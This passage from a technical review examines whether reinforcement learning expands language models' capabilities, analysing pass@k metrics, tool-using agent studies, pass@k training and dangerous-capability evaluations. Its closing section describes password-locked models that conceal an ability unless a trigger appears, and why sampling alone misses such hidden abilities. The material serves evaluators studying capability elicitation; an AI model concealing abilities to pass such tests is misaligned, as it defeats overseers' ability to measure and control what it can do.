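The counterargument is that RL supplied no new parts. Yuan and colleagues' model had already learned every function, the Manufactoria prompt lists every component, and Zhang and colleagues' models failed when pretraining contained too little of the second kind of story. On this view, RL taught models that had been stopping too early to go on to the next step, which is a much smaller change than learning a new way to reason.

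The argument in favor is that nearly every hard solution consists of familiar parts. A proof uses known rules of inference and a program uses known instructions, but we still credit whoever finds the right arrangement. Models with all the single skills also scored near zero on the combinations, so having the parts was not enough. Zhang and colleagues also found that correct solutions to their harder problems were structured less like those the model had seen in the more familiar kind of story.

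A calculation shows why both arguments sound right. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time and, after each one, goes on to the next with probability h. Its probability of solving a problem with n nested functions is then 0.9^n × h^(n−1). Now suppose RL raises only h, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Nested functions | Base model's p | Trained model's p | Base model's chance of a success in 1,024 attempts |
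|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 72.9% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 59.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 38.7% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 0.000004% | 20.6% | 0.004% |

Sharpening a single habit makes eight-function problems solvable. The base model already made the necessary choice at an individual step 10% of the time, but no feasible amount of sampling would have found a solution to the whole problem.

A capability boundary is defined by the whole problems a model can solve, so combining existing skills counts as expansion when the base model showed no success at the same budget. This kind of expansion matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do. But none of these experiments shows RL teaching a skill whose parts the model lacked, and the near-zero scores on unfamiliar kinds of motion suggest that this is much harder. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could also teach the basic skills.

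### Attempts and rounds for tool-using agents

An agent is a model that can act during an attempt, for example by searching a document collection, and use the results to decide what to do next. Testing an agent therefore means limiting the rounds of interaction in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds. The paper estimates it separately for each T, with the usual unbiased estimator for pass@k. With T = 0 the agent can't use its tools, and the measure reduces to pass@k.

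More attempts can't always make up for fewer search rounds per attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need to look up the film, read the director's name, and then look up the director. With one round per attempt, it can find the name but can't then search for it. Every new attempt starts without the name, no matter how many came before. The agent can succeed only if it can name the director without searching, guesses the nationality, or happens to retrieve the document about the director on its first search.

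Zhai and colleagues tested three categories of 100 problems each. The control category was MATH-500 problems, solved without tools. The other two were comparison and bridge questions from HotPotQA, where each question draws on two Wikipedia paragraphs. Comparison questions name both things to look up, so the two searches are independent. Bridge questions are like the film example. Each HotPotQA question came with its own ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and a simple keyword search returned one at a time.

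The table gives the scores of the base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, from 64 attempts at each value of T.

| Rounds allowed | Comparison, 1 attempt | Comparison, 64 attempts | Bridge, 1 attempt | Bridge, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 6% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 84% | 30.7% | 67% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 82% | 34.1% | 76% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 81% | 35.9% | 76% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 82% | 36.3% | 77% |

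The second search matters less than the film example suggests. With only one search per attempt, the base model answered 67 of the 100 bridge questions at least once, and allowing a second search added nine more. Many of the questions must have been answerable with a single search.

The table also contradicts a claim about the metric. Zhai and colleagues give a proof that PASS@(k,T) can never fall as T grows, because an attempt that succeeds within two rounds would also be allowed under a limit of five. But on comparison questions, single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. Each figure averages 6,400 attempts, so this is not noise. The proof assumes the agent behaves the same way under every limit. In practice, an agent that has to answer after two searches may get the answer right, but keep searching and get it wrong when it is allowed five.

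### Five questions gained, one lost

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of the base model on 200 HotPotQA questions. They trained the RL version using GRPO with a reward for the exact answer, and the SFT version to imitate 200 example solutions they assembled from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs are relevant. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt at a HotPotQA question allowed up to five rounds.

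| Category | Base | SFT | RL | SFT, gained and lost | RL, gained and lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 1 |

The paper concludes that RL enlarges what the agent can do on tasks that need one search to inform the next. These numbers are too small to support that. With five bridge questions gained and one lost, the paired test on gains and losses gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22.

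The effect also appears on comparison questions, where RL gained five and lost one too, which the paper describes as a small expansion. Pooling the two categories gives ten gained and two lost, with a p-value of 0.04. This is suggestive, but the comparison was chosen after the results were known, and it supports a general benefit from training on HotPotQA rather than a special benefit for chained searches.

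The difference between RL and SFT on bridge questions is larger. RL solved nine that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed (p = 0.02). Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the learning signal, since both models trained on the same 200 questions. But the amount of training also differed, as the RL model learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts over 55 hours, and the SFT model from 200 written solutions in about 12 minutes. The SFT model also used far fewer search strategies, averaging 15 different query sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for RL. The result is fair evidence that RL preserved more of the model's reach than this particular fine-tuning did, but it doesn't show that RL went beyond the base model.

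On bridge questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%) but four points better with 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. This unusual result deserves a better test, but the RL model may not have learned much, since its single-attempt accuracy fell on the kind of question it trained on. Its lead at 64 attempts is only four questions, and a copy saved 150 steps earlier solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model.

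Guessing may account for some of the changes. Many comparison questions offer two possible answers, and 64 attempts give a model plenty of chances to name the right one. Without any searches, the SFT model got 67% of the comparison questions and 20% of the bridge questions right at least once.

The paper's formal definition doesn't help settle the matter. It places a problem inside an agent's boundary if PASS@(k,T) is above zero as k grows without limit, which is true of every problem the agent has any nonzero chance of solving. Any language model given unlimited samples would solve practically every problem, so both agents' boundaries would already include nearly all problems and neither could expand. The experiment measured success within 64 attempts. The paper describes the gained problems as unsolvable for the base agent at any sampling budget, but 64 failures are compatible with a success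 probability of up to 4.6%.

Zhai and colleagues found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the search queries in the RL model's successful attempts, and that the RL model differed more in how it reasoned about the results. They conclude that RL shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, which points toward sharpening. In all five gained bridge questions, the base agent found the first paragraph but failed to use it to form a useful second search. RL may have made that step more reliable, much as it did for nested functions.

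The RL agent solved only six bridge questions that the base agent failed, so checking them directly would take little compute. A thousand more attempts at each question, from both models, would show whether the base agent keeps failing and the RL agent keeps succeeding. To find out whether RL specifically helps with chained searches, researchers would need many more questions, and ones that a single search can't answer. Zhai and colleagues list the small collections of ten paragraphs, the single 7-billion-parameter model and the 200 training questions as limits of the study.

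## Predicting what further training will bring out

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so developers want to predict what it will achieve before they start. They commonly use the starting model's pass@k at a large k. This can be a useful forecast even though it is not, in general, an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a paper on language models that can write text in any order, treats pass@k as effectively such a bound, but on the factory puzzles in DELTA, pass@128 went from zero to 100%.

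### Choosing a starting checkpoint

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions, then start RLVR from the version with the highest accuracy. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that version is the best starting point. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct in many ways, trained each version further with GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics tests. One GRPO run took up to five days on eight GPUs.

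The version that was most accurate before RLVR was often not the most accurate after it. In one comparison on MATH-500, fine-tuning Llama on varied examples without repetition gave about 5% lower accuracy before RLVR than repeating a smaller set, but about 6% higher accuracy afterward. The table gives the rank correlation between scores before RLVR and accuracy after it, where 1 means an identical order.

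| What differed between versions | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was the better predictor every time, but each correlation is based on few models. The first row covers 16 versions and the second covers 10. The third averages three groups drawn from about 17 versions. In a group of six, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94.

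Predicting the versions' final scores is harder than predicting how they will rank. Kang and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples and passes for Mistral, then fitted a line to half of the versions to predict the final scores of the other half. The line explained 57% of the variation in those scores when it used pass@64 and 29% when it used pass@1. The loss on held-out worked solutions, which measures how badly a model predicts their text, explained 79% and requires no sampling, but losses are comparable only between versions fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlations because its versions finished with similar scores regardless of how they were fine-tuned.

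The study therefore supports using pass@64 to rank versions of one model on mathematics. It doesn't show that RLVR only sharpens, because GRPO has more to learn from when a model succeeds more often within a group of 16 responses (the group size in these runs), and that would help expansion as well as sharpening.

A similar test can show whether a model is ready for RLVR. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured pass@k on its training problems, which included matching patients to clinical trials. It treated a low score as a sign that the model needed fine-tuning before RLVR. For problems with only a few possible labels, it used a stricter version of the metric that discounts lucky guesses.

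### Rewarding a group of responses

If RLVR works better on a model with wide coverage, a developer might first train the model to raise pass@k directly. For a problem the model solves with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, points out that training on pass@k therefore moves the weights in the same direction as ordinary training on that problem, and only the size of the update differs. With k = 8, the update is 7.5 times as large for a problem with p = 0.01, unchanged at about p = 0.26, and a sixteenth as large at p = 0.5.

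Training has to estimate this from samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) draws n responses, of which c are right. Each right response gets a reward of k/n. Each wrong one gets k/n multiplied by the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other n − 1 responses, because a group of k that includes it still succeeds if another member is right. Learning depends on the gap between the two rewards, since a reward that every response shares favors none of them. The table gives the gap for 16 responses.

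| Right responses | Gap, ordinary training (k = 1) | Gap, training on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.00008 |

A problem's only correct response counts about four times as much as in ordinary training, while a problem that the model solves half the time has almost no effect. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar rule with a different method in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. They give each possible group of k responses a reward of 1 if any response in it is correct, then normalize the rewards as GRPO does.

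*Don't Let Gains FADE* describes an earlier method that sets k equal to the number of responses per problem. A response then gets credit only if it is the only correct one, so a problem with two correct responses adds nothing to training. In Walder and Karkhanis's tests with 16 responses, this method gave a lower pass@16 on MATH than training with k = 8 (44.8% against 48.4% for Gemma 2 9B).

When every response is wrong, every reward is zero for any k. Yu concludes that pass@k gives no signal where it would be most useful, and that researchers should keep it as a diagnostic. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on pass@k made no more of them solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of k did worse.

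### The effect on pass@1

Walder and Karkhanis compared ordinary training with training on pass@8. They used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids.

| Model and test | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, trained on pass@8 | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, trained on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
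| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and programming, training on pass@8 raised pass@16 but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. On ARC-AGI-1, ordinary training stalled, while training on pass@8 raised both pass@1 and pass@16 a lot.

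(Some of the smaller differences deserve caution. The gain per attempt should shrink as k grows, but for Llama on programming after ordinary training, a second attempt adds 0.07 points and the next two add 0.9 points each. The scores at different k probably come from separate samples or checkpoints.)

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on pass@k can lower pass@1, even though both objectives push the model in the same direction on each problem. Training on pass@k gives rarely solved problems more influence over the shared weights, and if their updates tend to hurt performance on the rest, average accuracy drops. The paper measured this in a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 627 easy problems and 29 hard ones. With equal weights, the combined update would have raised average accuracy. With pass@k weights, the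 29 hard problems dominated the update, which would have lowered it. The measurement left out all problems of medium difficulty, which exaggerates the contrast.

Their training experiment is more direct. Over five runs, 500 steps of training on pass@8 raised a small Qwen model's pass@8 on MATH-500 by 1.65 points and lowered its pass@1 by 2.40 points.

The loss is avoidable. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they measured. Chen, Qin and colleagues also trained with a larger k first on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles.

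| Training | 7B model, pass@1 | 7B model, pass@k | 32B model, pass@1 | 32B model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| On pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| On pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

Much of the smaller model's last gain came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The larger model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone, and gained little overall from the two-stage method. Together with the ARC-AGI-1 results, this suggests that training on pass@k helps most where ordinary training stalls because successes are rare.

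The cryptography result is also evidence against treating pass@k as an upper limit. Before the final stage, the smaller model's pass@k on those puzzles was 39.7%, far below the single-attempt accuracy it later reached.

### Why a trained-for score proves less

Once a developer trains on pass@k, a rise in pass@k is weaker evidence of new ability, because the model can raise it by varying its guesses. Suppose every question in a test has four possible answers and the model doesn't know which is correct. If it repeats one guess per question, its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 25%. If it picks at random each time, pass@1 stays at 25% but pass@4 rises to 68%.

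Chen, Qin and colleagues found that training on pass@k made a model's wrong answers to maze problems more varied, while ordinary training didn't. They interpret the variety as better exploration, and it may be, but more varied answers would raise pass@k on guessable problems even if the model explored no better.

Random variety doesn't make a single answer more likely to be right, so the pass@1 gains on ARC-AGI-1 are better evidence of learning than the pass@16 gains on mathematics. They still don't establish expansion, because the comparison is between two trained models at no more than 16 attempts. Establishing expansion would require testing the original model with many more attempts than the k used in training, and either checking the reasoning or allowing for guessing.

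### What a zero leaves open in a safety test

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code. If a model fails every attempt, the evaluators can conclude only that p, its chance of success on each attempt, is probably below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Further training could make a small p large. The table assumes, for illustration, that training multiplies the odds of success by 100.

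| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible p | p after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 83% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 23% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 3.5% |

Ten failures rule out an ability that works nearly every time under the tested prompt, tools and length limit, but they don't rule out one that modest training would make reliable.

Even without further training, the number of attempts evaluators sample should depend on how many a misuser could make. If a misuser can try K times and recognize a success, evaluators need about 58 × K attempts, all failures, to be 95% confident that the misuser's chance of at least one success is below 5%. For a misuser with 100 attempts, that is roughly 5,800.

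Sampling at that scale is often impractical, and some behaviors are far rarer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that n samples can't distinguish a probability of one in 10^10 from one in 10^20 when both are much smaller than 1/n. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead forecasts rarer cases from the prompts most likely to draw out a behavior. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes that approach as well suited to anticipating when failures will appear at scale, and offers its own method for estimating the probability of one particular event.

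Finding examples of a rare behavior is harder still. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for generating them, with behaviors as simple as matching a text pattern, and found none that was both efficient and faithful to what the model would write. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples until the behavior appears and then fine-tunes the model on those examples. This baseline has nothing to train on if the behavior never appears in the samples.

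All these methods measure the model in its current state, so they don't forecast what training would add. Qu and colleagues' hard problems give some idea of how often a model still fails a problem after training. Ordinary RLVR eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems the model had failed 128 times, though some of these may have been within reach before training.

Qu and colleagues added the opening of a human-written solution to each prompt, choosing the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings, and the model solved about 10% more of the hard problems than with standard training. The model wasn't trained to imitate the human text, but the openings gave it outside information, so the gain didn't come from RLVR alone. In a safety test, evaluators should therefore try partial hints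 before they treat a score of zero as reassuring. They should also check whether responses hit the length limit, because Qu and colleagues found that models readily learn to shorten their reasoning on problems where this happens.

A model may also fail because it has learned to hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) built such models by training them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak model otherwise. Evaluators can then test their methods on a hidden ability they know is there. Without the password, extra attempts mostly produce more of what the weak model would have written, so drawing more samples is a poor substitute for fine-tuning the model and testing it again.
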